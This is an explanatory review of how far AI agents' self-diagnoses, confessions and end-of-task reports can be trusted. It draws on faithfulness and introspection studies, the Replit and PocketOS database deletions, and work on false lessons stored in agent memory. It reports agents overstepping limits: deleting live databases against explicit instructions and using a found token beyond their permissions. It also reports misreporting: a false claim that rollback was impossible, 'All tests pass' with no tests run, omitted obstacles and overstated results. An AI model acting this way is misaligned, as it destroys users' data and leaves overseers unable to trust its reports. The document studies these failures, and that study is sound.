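| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |

Each model's score is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of case, so random answers would score 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, so a model's crediting a suggestion was weak evidence that the suggestion had mattered.

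Smith and Miller's objection about the stockings can also be made against these tests. The model sees only the version with the suggestion, and has to judge what it would have done without it. But an agent explaining a mistake faces the same problem. If it says an old script caused the mistake, it implies that it would have written a different filter without the script, and it hasn't seen that run either.

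The test that comes closest to self-diagnosis is in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), in which six frontier models judged the ages of writers, learned that they had been wrong and explained why. The models blamed the text or the set-up of the test in only 4 of 603 sessions. But taking responsibility didn't go with better judgement, and the model that named its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. Because each session was separate, the results don't show that the models had failed to learn from their explanations, but they are a clear reason not to treat a frank admission as insight.

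### Self-explanations that help predict behaviour

The best evidence in favour of untrained self-explanations comes from a different test. If a model's stated reasons are true, they should help someone else predict what it will do in a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two respects. A model judged whether the first patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Another model then predicted the first model's answer for the second patient, once with the explanation and once without it.

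Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it adds 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, a gain of 30%. The average gain ranged from 11% to 37% across models. Explanations therefore contain information about how models decide.

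Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful than the replacements in every model family.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
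| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

The advantage is consistent but small. Another model's explanation gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, so an outsider could provide most of what the explanations conveyed. The remaining difference suggests some self-knowledge, and it also appeared in the Gemma models, which don't reason privately before answering. But the difference could come from a model's general knowledge of how it tends to weigh evidence as easily as from access to what happened in a particular case.

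Explanations can also mislead. For 5–15% of the pairs, depending on the model, an explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The principle sounds reasonable and fits the first decision but not the second, so it can't have been the whole reason.

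### Training models to explain themselves

Training can make a model's explanations much more accurate when it checks them against the model's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues labelled Qwen3-8B's own answers by whether the suggestion had changed them, then trained the model to say in its final line whether it had. The model's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, rose from 0.49 to 0.86. On a larger set of questions, all four open models they trained scored higher than every frontier model without this training. Training a model to acknowledge the suggestion only in its reasoning did not have the same effect. That model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer that users see.

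Developers can therefore partly correct the problem described in the third premise of the argument for distrust. The improvement was limited, however, because training on users' suggestions alone made models worse at crediting other sources, such as search results. Zhou and colleagues also say they aren't claiming that the trained models introspect, since a model could learn when suggestions usually sway it without consulting its own states.

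Researchers disagree about whether trained models have privileged access to their own computations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to say whether removing a hint would change its answer, and to what. It was exactly right in 83.4% of cases, up from 8.9% without training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to answer the same questions about Qwen, was right in 58.1%. Part of Qwen's advantage may come from simulation, since it can work through the question itself to find what it would answer without the hint.

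In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence that such explanations depend on a model's own behaviour. They trained models to explain themselves using examples from an earlier version of the same model, while limiting how far its behaviour could change. Some behaviour still changed, which occasionally made the training examples out of date. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, a model that had only memorized its examples would have described the old behaviour. Instead, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on three tasks.

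The researchers also altered the activations of models trained on hints. Changes that shifted a model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 for models whose behaviour the researchers had allowed to drift, and those models described their old behaviour better than their new behaviour. Training can apparently connect an explanation to the computation behind an action, but only under some conditions.

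The advantage may not extend to more varied mistakes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and find its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program and gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model about what the code did. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

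Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict which edits would change their own behaviour. The models got much better at this, even on kinds of prompt they hadn't trained on. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The trained models also did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the conversation. For ordinary mistakes, current evidence indicates that a model can learn to name likely causes, but not that it knows them better than a capable observer would.

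Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because their specific, confident claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong. Such claims are at least easy to test. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation at about $1–2.

The same method can test part of the export agent's account. If the agent attributes the error to the old script, the harness can return to the step where the agent wrote the query and rerun it 30 times with the script and 30 times without it. If the postcode filter appears equally often in both sets, the script wasn't the reason. The agent's claim that it assumed the filter removed only test accounts is harder to test. The harness could add a note saying that the filter also removes real customers, then check whether the agent stops copying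 it. A change would show that the information affects what the agent does, but not that the agent had assumed the opposite when it made the mistake.

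## Explanations after accidents and reports at the end of a task

A researcher can rerun a step thirty times to find out whether an agent's stated reason was the real one. A company that has just lost its database usually just asks the agent what happened, because it has more urgent work to do. In two well-known accidents, the agent readily gave an explanation, and other people later established enough facts to check parts of it.

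### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent made by Replit. The agent deleted the live database. According to Leo's Lightbulbs' *Oopsie Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data*, the database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, and Lemkin had told the agent eleven times not to touch the live system.

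The agent admitted that it had changed the database without permission and quoted the instruction it had broken, which was in a file called replit.md. It also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked.

The admission was easy to check against the file and the log. The statement about the rollback concerned Replit's service, and nothing in the record of the deletion could support it. Perhaps the agent had no information about rollbacks and guessed. "I have not tried a rollback" would have been true and more useful to Lemkin.

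Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) repeated the false statement, reporting as fact that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. The flyingpenguin blog post *Failure to RTFM Leads to Viral Integrity Vibe Breach by Replit* faulted Lemkin for believing the agent without reading the manual. That seems harsh, since the agent was Replit's own product and a customer could reasonably expect it to describe the service correctly.

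Many people said that Replit's agent had lied. A lie requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, and nobody could have established with much confidence what the agent believed. Beliefs are hard to establish for a model. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide a habit or belief. Three relied on the models' activations or word probabilities, and their median accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The fourth, a judge that read the models' private reasoning, reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

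The agent had also created about 4,000 fake user accounts. Leo's Lightbulbs reports that it did so to hide the damage, while a Replit spokesperson blamed "hallucinations". The accounts fit either explanation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to keep the agent away from live systems and to add a planning-only mode, neither of which requires knowing why the agent ignored its instructions.

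### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, based mostly on the account of the founder, Jer Crane, describes how the company's coding agent deleted its live database on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the software for testing changes, when it had trouble with a login credential. In an unrelated file it found a token, a string of characters that gives a program access to a service, and used it to send a request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The request deleted the storage volume that held the database in nine seconds. Some rental companies could then no longer find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

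Crane asked the agent to explain. It wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, and continued, "I guessed instead of verifying. I ran a destructive action without being asked." It added that it hadn't understood what it was doing.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was long-lived and gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens with narrower access, but the page for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. When a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, they had 48 hours to undo the deletion before it took effect. The agent had instead used an older endpoint (an address to which programs send requests) that deleted volumes immediately.

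Crane believed the backups were gone too, and began rebuilding the records from payments, calendars and emails. But the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway recovered the data and later added the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. In both accidents, people thought they had lost data that still existed, misled by an agent in one case and by a dashboard in the other.

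None of the human accounts is impartial, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product. Railway's statements about the token and the missing delay are credible partly because they count against the company. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else. That is a guess about the model's processing, and it has no more support than the agent's own explanation.

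### Checking the confession against the log

The agent's confession combines statements about its actions with statements about its state of mind.

| What the agent wrote | What a complete log could establish |
|---|---|
| It ran a destructive action | Whether it sent the deletion request and what Railway replied |
| Nobody had asked for this | Whether any message from the user requested a deletion |
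| It violated every principle it was given | Which written rules the request broke, and whether that was all of them |
| It guessed instead of verifying | Whether it checked what the volume contained, but not whether it was unsure |
| It didn't understand what it was doing | Nothing directly |

Railway's records confirm the first statement. The fourth is easy to misread, because a log can show that the model didn't check but not that it guessed. A model that was confident and wrong would leave the same log as one that was unsure and took a chance. A rule such as "ask when unsure" would help prevent only the second kind of error.

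Testing the last statement requires an experiment like those in the previous section. Crane could restore the conversation to the point just before the request and ask the model what the command would delete. If the model correctly named the live database, its claim that it hadn't understood would look doubtful. Even this result wouldn't be conclusive, because the question might prompt the model to work out something it hadn't during the run.

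### What the confession left out

Even if the confession was entirely true, it would explain only part of the loss, because several changes outside the agent would have prevented or limited the damage without any change in the agent's behavior. Railway would have refused the request if the token had been restricted to staging. Crane could have cancelled the deletion if the endpoint had delayed it by 48 hours. Crane would also have known that the backups still existed if the dashboard had continued to show them.

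The agent could hardly have described these conditions from its own log. It had the token and Railway's reply, but no record of how someone at PocketOS had created the token or that the dashboard treated deletions differently. Someone had to ask Railway for this information, because asking the agent more questions would not have supplied it.

When an explanation covers only the agent's conduct, people are also more likely to look for ways to fix that conduct, such as a stricter instruction to verify. According to Crane, PocketOS had already given the agent explicit safety rules. Another rule might have helped, but the delay protects the data whether or not the next agent follows its rules. The confession still had some practical value because it identified a missing check that a harness could enforce. For example, the harness could block any deletion until the agent has listed the volume's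 contents and a person has approved the request.

### Questions that invite confessions

After an accident, people tend to ask accusing questions, and chatbots tend to agree with the accusations. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes the familiar exchange in which a user points out an error and the chatbot readily admits it, then makes another.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had probably pressed Replit's agent until it admitted to making things up. Lemkin also had it write an apology to Replit's support staff. Goedecke thinks that extracting admissions makes a model write more like an incompetent assistant and commit further errors, because a model continues a conversation in keeping with what is already there. Goedecke recommends correcting the mistake matter-of-factly, or returning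 to the point just before it and rewording the request. The argument is based on how language models work rather than on an experiment, and Goedecke infers the pressure on Replit's agent from Lemkin's posts.

Training may also contribute. Goedecke mentions a version of GPT-4o that was excessively agreeable, a problem OpenAI blamed on training with users' thumbs-up ratings. A user who already believes the agent was careless may prefer an answer that confirms that belief.

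Several experiments show that wording can change a model's answers. The University of Waterloo's *Large language models validate misinformation, research finds* reports that the format of a question could lead GPT-3, an early model, to agree with misinformation. A study described in PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way* also found that framing had large effects, especially for controversial claims. These studies concern facts about the world. The tests by Zhou and colleagues in the previous section come closer to testing a confession, because some models readily said that a user's suggestion had influenced their answer when it had made no difference.

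Cooney and colleagues measured false confessions more directly, by asking models about traits that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, confessed to such traits on 17.5–20% of questions, compared with 0–2.5% for two Qwen models. How reliable a confession is depends on how often the model confesses to things it didn't do. Suppose half of all accusations are true and a model admits 95% of the true ones. If it also admits 20% of the false ones, an admission is true with probability 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.10), or about 0.83. If it admits only 2.5% of the false ones, the probability is about 0.97.

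None of these experiments compares an accusing question with a neutral one after the same failed run, so the size of the effect on agents' diagnoses is unknown. A developer can get a rough idea by accusing the agent of something the log shows it didn't do. If the export agent never ran a delete command, the developer could ask it, in a separate copy of the conversation, why it deleted 600 customers. If the agent apologizes, the developer knows that it can apologize for something it didn't do. In the real investigation, it would be better to say, "List the commands you ran between the last correct row count and the first wrong one, with their results."

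### What coding agents report about ordinary work

Agents write most of their reports after ordinary tasks, when no one has accused them of anything. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. To compare the agent's final message in each session with the harness's log, they used a language model to split the message into separate claims and simple rules to match those claims to actions in the log. A language model judged the claims that the rules couldn't match.

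On average, a final message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The researchers also gave a model only the message and asked it to list the types of action the message implied. Its lists scored 0.20 against the real logs, where 1 is a perfect match.

Coverage was low largely because the reports were much shorter than the sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of the actions. A sentence such as "I read all the configuration files" would count as one action even if the agent had read twenty files.

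Leaving something out also doesn't make a report false. Suppose the export agent reads 40 files, runs the job and gets 9,400 rows when it expected 10,000. "I exported the customer table" omits nearly everything but says nothing false about what the agent did. "I read 40 files and exported all 10,000 customers" is false, even though it covers far more of the log. The reader doesn't need to know about the 40 files, but the missing rows would change what they do next. An omission is misleading when it hides a fact like that, and counting unmentioned actions doesn't show whether it does. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the log in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

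### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps in their stated plans, and a larger departure did not make it more likely that a developer would later change the agents' code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the final report described what the agents had done or what they had planned.

They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing. They then found the longest sequence of steps that the report shared with the plan, in the same order, and did the same for the log. Dividing each length by the length of the report gives C(R, P) and C(R, L), and the difference is what they call the repair index:

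Repair index = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

For example, suppose an agent plans to read a query, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the query but doesn't run the tests, then reports that it edited the query and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan, so C(R, P) is 1. Only the edit is in the log, so C(R, L) is 0.5. The index is 0.5, and a positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

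Across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the index rose as the work departed further from the plan (correlation 0.55), and in the sessions with the largest departures, the reports did resemble the abandoned plan more.

Some of this rise may come from how the index is calculated. The index can be positive only if the agent departed from the plan, because when the log contains every planned step in the planned order, any steps that the report shares with the plan also appear in the log. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but that doesn't remove this effect. They could estimate its size by pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session.

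The six types are also so coarse that a false claim about tests may still match the log, since running a test and searching through test files can both count as executing a command. The drift towards the plan is a reason to read the log when an agent has changed course, but it doesn't show that the report is false or that the agent meant to mislead.

### A model judge that accepted unsupported claims

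Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims had no support in the log. Before relying on the model judge, they judged 99 of the same cases by hand without seeing its verdicts.

| Human verdict | Judge accepted the claim | Judge rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (36 claims) | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported (63 claims) | 37 | 26 |

The judge accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported. Its agreement with the coder was not far above chance (Cohen's kappa 0.185). Its rejections were more informative than its approvals, since the coder agreed with 26 of its 33 rejections (79%) but only 29 of its 66 approvals (44%). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the judge's overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, although they think the true figure is probably higher.

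The 63 unsupported claims shouldn't be treated as an error rate for agents' reports either, because the researchers sampled only claims that the simple rules had failed to match and chose the sample to include each kind of verdict. A claim without support in the log may also be true. In one session an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files. The tests might have passed if the agent had run them, but it had no result to base the statement on. Another agent reported pushing its changes to a shared repository when its log contained no such command.

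### Unmentioned obstacles and overstated results

Newer models don't necessarily write better reports. OpenAI found in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle and reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

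A report that leaves out an obstacle can mislead its reader even when the rest of it is true. Suppose an agent can't find this month's price list, uses last month's and reports that the invoices are ready. The invoices exist, but the client wouldn't want to send them. The effect of the Codex instructions suggests that the models can often report an obstacle when asked to, so an omission doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to notice it.

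Agents may also claim more than they achieved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a method of training models that would match a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, but the agents' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch could tell that they were exaggerated because it had measured the human method's improvement.

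A report can give a similar impression without a false statement by citing evidence selectively. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes agents that spent up to six days on questions from unpublished research papers. They sent their drafts to several automatic reviewing tools, gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports. The agents' own reviews had never recommended acceptance, and human experts rejected both of the agents' papers. One expert also found the writing so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agents had done. More hedging would not have helped that reader, who needed to know which statements rested on results.

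### What guidance asks of a report

According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI suggests prompts that tell the model to state its assumptions, check with the user before any irreversible or destructive action, and write a final answer that makes sense to someone who hasn't followed the work. Stating assumptions would help with the price list, because the agent would have to mention that it had used last month's. It would help less with "All tests pass", because an agent presents that as a result, not as an assumption.

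The guidance also advises developers to reconsider old instructions such as "be concise", because the new model is already briefer by default. A developer could test whether such an instruction makes omissions more frequent by planting an obstacle in a task and counting how often the agent mentions it, with and without the instruction.

Other advice relies less on what the agent writes. In Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents, discussed in the first section, the test is whether the reservation is in the database, whatever the agent tells the customer. Abdelwahab recommends that people review proposed changes before they take effect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software should link each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and mark any outcome that has no such action in the log. These approaches are compatible with OpenAI's. A readable report helps a person see what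 to check, and the links let them check it. The links matter more when a mistake would be serious, because a clear and complete report can still be wrong.

### Rewriting a diagnosis

The PocketOS confession would have been more useful if it had separated what the agent observed from what it concluded. Suppose the agent had written this overconfident version: "I deleted the production database and its backups because I guessed that the volume belonged to staging. The data is gone." The illustrative rewrite below uses only what the agent and Crane could have known soon after the deletion.

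| Kind of statement | Rewritten text | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | I sent a request to delete a volume, using a token from an unrelated file. Railway accepted it. You had not asked for a deletion. | Read the log and the user's messages |
| Observation | You report that the live service has lost its data and that the dashboard shows no backups. | Open the service and the dashboard |
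| Inference | The volume probably held the live database, because the data disappeared immediately after the request. The token must have covered that volume, because Railway accepted the request. | Ask Railway what the volume contained and what the token allowed |
| Untested guess | I may have treated the volume as part of staging. | Rerun the step with the volume clearly labelled |
| Untested guess | The backups may be gone, or the dashboard may have stopped showing them. | Ask Railway before rebuilding anything |

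The new version is longer, but the added information would change what Crane does next. "The data is gone" suggests rebuilding the records by hand, while the last row suggests contacting Railway first. The new version covers the agent's possible confusion about staging in one line because nobody has to resolve it before recovering the data.

These labels don't guarantee accuracy, because an agent could put "All tests pass" under "observation" without having run a test. The harness can prevent this by requiring every observation to cite a log entry or a user's message, and by copying the cited text into the report. If the agent cites a search through the test files as evidence that the tests passed, the reader will see the search command next to the claim.

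## What happens when a false diagnosis is stored as a lesson

A person who doubts an agent's report can ask to see the log, but when an agent stores its own diagnosis as a lesson, the next reader is usually the same model, which may have no log to check the lesson against.

Suppose the time filter is dropping valid rows from the export. The agent suspects this and reruns the job with the filter off, but the database connection fails during the rerun and the export is missing rows again. The agent stores a lesson: "Turning off the time filter never restores the rows. The source file is incomplete."

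### How a false lesson sustains itself

The next day's export is short too.

1. The agent reads the lesson and refreshes the source file instead of testing the filter.
2. The filter drops the rows again, so the export fails.
3. The agent reflects with the old lesson in its context and concludes that the refresh was incomplete.
4. It stores this conclusion as a second lesson, which seems to confirm the first.

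The memory now contains two lessons that agree, but the agent has tested the filter only once, and a dropped connection spoiled that test.

A false lesson is especially hard to correct when it tells the agent never to do something. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a service always returns errors with a certain parameter. The agent will avoid that call and so never collect the evidence that would refute its belief. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because an agent that believes a service always works will keep using it until it fails. If a service works in four calls out of five and fails at random in the rest, an agent that gives up on it after one failure has an 89% chance of giving up within ten calls (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

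Deleting a false lesson may not stop the error from returning. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that the records of runs made under the lesson remain, and an agent that draws new lessons from those records may arrive at the same error. They called a lesson harmful if agents succeeded less often when they had retrieved it. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons were more likely to be harmful if they came from runs that had used a harmful lesson. This is only an association, and some lessons may have been labeled harmful because they came up in harder tasks.

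A false lesson can also override correct reasoning. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. The agent recognized that the correct answer to a new problem was 61, but still doubled it and answered 122.

### Near-identical reflections in ALFWorld

Dixit and colleagues looked for self-sustaining errors in published logs from Reflexion, the method described in the first section. GPT-3.5 had attempted 134 tasks in simulated households, up to 15 times each. On 50 of the tasks, it failed at least once and wrote a reflection.

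To find memories that had stopped changing, they measured how often the agent repeated itself:

Repetition rate = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one / all reflections after the first

Two reflections count as near copies if a text-comparison program scores their similarity at 0.85 or more, where 1 means identical. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four are near copies, its rate is 0.75. The rate was at least 0.5 in 16 of the 50 households, and Dixit and colleagues call the agents' memories in those households frozen.

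The agent wrote 121 reflections across the 16 households, and none named the object the task was about. One task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All 14 reflections on it were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the environment restated the correct task before every attempt. In other households, the agent got the destination right but named a different object.

Both measures are crude. An agent that kept repeating a correct diagnosis would also have a high repetition rate, and a reflection can name the mug and still give the wrong cause. A score of 0 out of 121 is extreme enough to need confirmation. Dixit and colleagues identified each task from the name of its game file and compared it with the old logs. If the files and logs didn't match, the reflections would appear to be about the wrong task even if they were about the right one. A new run of ordinary Reflexion with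 GPT-3.5 could rule this out, but the paper doesn't report one.

### What changed without the memory

Frozen memories might result from difficult tasks rather than cause failure. To test this, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks without any memory, allowing up to ten attempts at each. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, though they had taken seven and eight attempts with its reflections. It still failed the other 14, which suggests that the model couldn't do them and that false memories caused only part of the trouble.

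Even this conclusion is uncertain, because the paper is inconsistent about how the agent did with its memory. The text gives an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the 16 tasks, but a table marks all 16 as unsolved and lists between 2 and 14 attempts for each. If these are attempts needed for success, as the text implies, the agent solved ten of the other 14 tasks within ten attempts with its reflections and none without them. Memory would then have helped more often than it harmed.

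Dixit and colleagues also tried replacing the agent's self-diagnosis with facts from the log. A program extracted every action that had received the reply "Nothing happens" and every action the agent had repeated in a loop. It added these to the prompt for the next reflection, along with the task description. The agent now named the right object in 134 of 156 reflections (86%), and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, since the prompt restated the task. But the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, including the two it had solved without memory.

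Using ordinary Reflexion, a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections. But it too solved only two tasks, and its repetition rate was still 0.53. It also made a new kind of mistake: it wrote its reflections as numbered plans, then sent lines of planning text to the simulator as commands. Newer models may therefore no longer make the tomato error, but naming the right object did little to help the agent complete its tasks.

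### Feedback that names the error

Dixit and colleagues suggest that agents invent causes when they learn only whether an attempt passed or failed. Unit tests, which check a program on particular inputs, give more detail by showing which check failed. The table compares how often memories froze under the two kinds of feedback.

| Benchmark | Feedback | Frozen memories |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | Pass or fail | 16 of 50 (32%) |
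| WebShop, online shopping | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| HumanEval, short Python functions | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) |

In WebShop, 56% of the reflections in frozen memories described the error, such as clicking the wrong item, but did not state which requirement the item failed to meet.

The benchmarks differ in much more than feedback, so the table can't show that the unit tests caused the difference in results. In a more direct test, the researchers put the exact failed check into the reflection prompt for the four frozen HumanEval problems. The agent solved two, the same number as before. It wrote reflections on only two of the problems. These all named the type of error, but the repetition rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 on one problem and to 1.00 on the other.

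The DecompGym results from the first section are better evidence that detailed feedback helps, since agents there did best when a judge named the defect. Cheng and colleagues also found that the effect of reflection differed between models. Reflection raised the number of problems that Claude Sonnet 5 solved within three attempts from 61 to 78 out of 81. GPT-6 Luna, whose failures were mostly results that missed their target, solved 75 with reflection and 76 without it.

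### The case for learning from reflections

Developers who use reflections can reply that not every lesson in memory needs to be true. If the system tracks which lessons lead to success, it can favour those and let the others fall out of use. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence for this view.

In one study, a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, was trained to reflect after every attempt. Each reflection contains an estimate of how much of the task the agent completed, a prediction of whether it succeeded, and a lesson. The agent can receive a reward for partial progress based on the estimate. The lesson is stored in memory with an initial usefulness score of 0.5, which rises or falls depending on whether later attempts that use the lesson succeed.

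To choose lessons for a new task, the system considers how similar the tasks are, how useful each lesson has been and how often it has been tried. The last part is a bonus for rarely used lessons:

Bonus = √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of times the system has retrieved any lesson, and n is the number of times it has retrieved this one. After 1,000 retrievals, a lesson retrieved once has a bonus of 2.63 and a lesson retrieved 100 times has a bonus of 0.26. The system therefore tries a lesson again even if it failed on its first use. During training, half of the attempts use no lessons, so the agent can discover that something its lessons warn against works.

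RetroAgent succeeded on 95.6% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.3% and 66.9% for GRPO, a standard training method that rewards each attempt by comparing it with others at the same task. Training the reflections was part of the reason. On WebShop, success rose from 75.8% to 82.3% as the researchers gave this training more weight. The training rewarded the model only for correctly predicting whether it had succeeded and did not test whether the lesson was true.

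The lessons account for only part of RetroAgent's gain on WebShop. Giving less weight to later rewards, a change that involves no reflection, raised GRPO's success rate from 66.9% to 74.7%, about half of RetroAgent's improvement. When the researchers turned off the memory after training, RetroAgent still succeeded on 77.1% of tasks.

The way the system chose lessons also mattered. Adding lessons chosen by similarity alone to the version of GRPO with a 74.7% success rate reduced its success to 70.1%. Considering usefulness scores as well didn't help (69.5%), but adding the bonus for rarely used lessons raised success to 78.6%. This is good evidence for trying lessons repeatedly instead of judging them by early results.

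### Comparing lessons with plain retries

An agent that reflects on a failure usually gets another attempt, and another attempt often succeeds without any reflection. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests on WebShop, RetroAgent led GRPO by 15.4 points on the first attempt. Within three attempts, RetroAgent solved 99.0% of tasks and GRPO solved 97.1%, which narrowed the lead to 1.9 points, although by then there was little room to improve.

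*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods directly. Each method started from the same first attempt and had up to five more. The table shows the percentage of WebShop tasks each method solved.

| Model | Plain retries | Reflexion | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 | 51 | 61 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 39 | 55 | 56 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50 | 46 | 58 |

Across these models and a second benchmark, Reflexion did better than plain retries in four of six settings and worse in two. Two later memory methods also had mixed results. VEX², which Bai and colleagues designed, did better than plain retries in all six, though the advantage for GLM could be due to chance. After a failure, VEX² has the model write several possible strategies and divide the remaining attempts between them. Like the ranked list of causes in an earlier section, this avoids relying on a single explanation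 of the failure.

In DecompGym, reflection's early lead over fresh attempts nearly disappeared as agents made more attempts. By the tenth attempt, agents without reflection had solved 963 of the 972 cases, a total that agents with reflection had reached by the third. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reflection mainly speeds up recovery, which is valuable when attempts are expensive.

Small models may gain nothing from reflecting on their errors. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that reflection did worse than fresh attempts for a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters. With 7 billion parameters, reflection did about as well as fresh attempts but required 2.5 times as much output. Very capable models may not benefit from stored experience either. *REM* (2026) found that the same stored experience helped coding agents of middling ability but lowered the success rate of the strongest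 by several percentage points, though it ran each model only once under each condition.

### How a false lesson can help

A false lesson can still help an agent succeed by making its next attempt different. Bai and colleagues studied this on ALFWorld by showing an agent its reflections before some attempts and withholding them before others. The agent exactly repeated a failed sequence of actions in about 11% of attempts when it saw its reflections and 38% when it didn't. None of the 304 exact repeats succeeded, while 137 of the 704 changed attempts did. Blaming the source file could help the export agent if it kept the agent from running the same faulty job again.

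The agent solved 81.3% of tasks when it saw the reflections three quarters of the time, 76.1% when it always saw them and 74.6% when it never did. These differences could be due to chance. But when it always saw the reflections, the agent solved more than a dozen tasks that it failed when it never saw them, and the reverse was true of more than a dozen others.

A lesson may also help without a true diagnosis, by getting the agent to change something. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retried 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to repair Python programs. Plain retries fixed 29.8%, retries with a written lesson fixed 37.2%, and retries with the record of the failed attempt fixed 39.2%, though the gains could be due to chance. About 31% of plain retries left the code unchanged, compared with 18% of those with a lesson, which may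 explain part of the gain.

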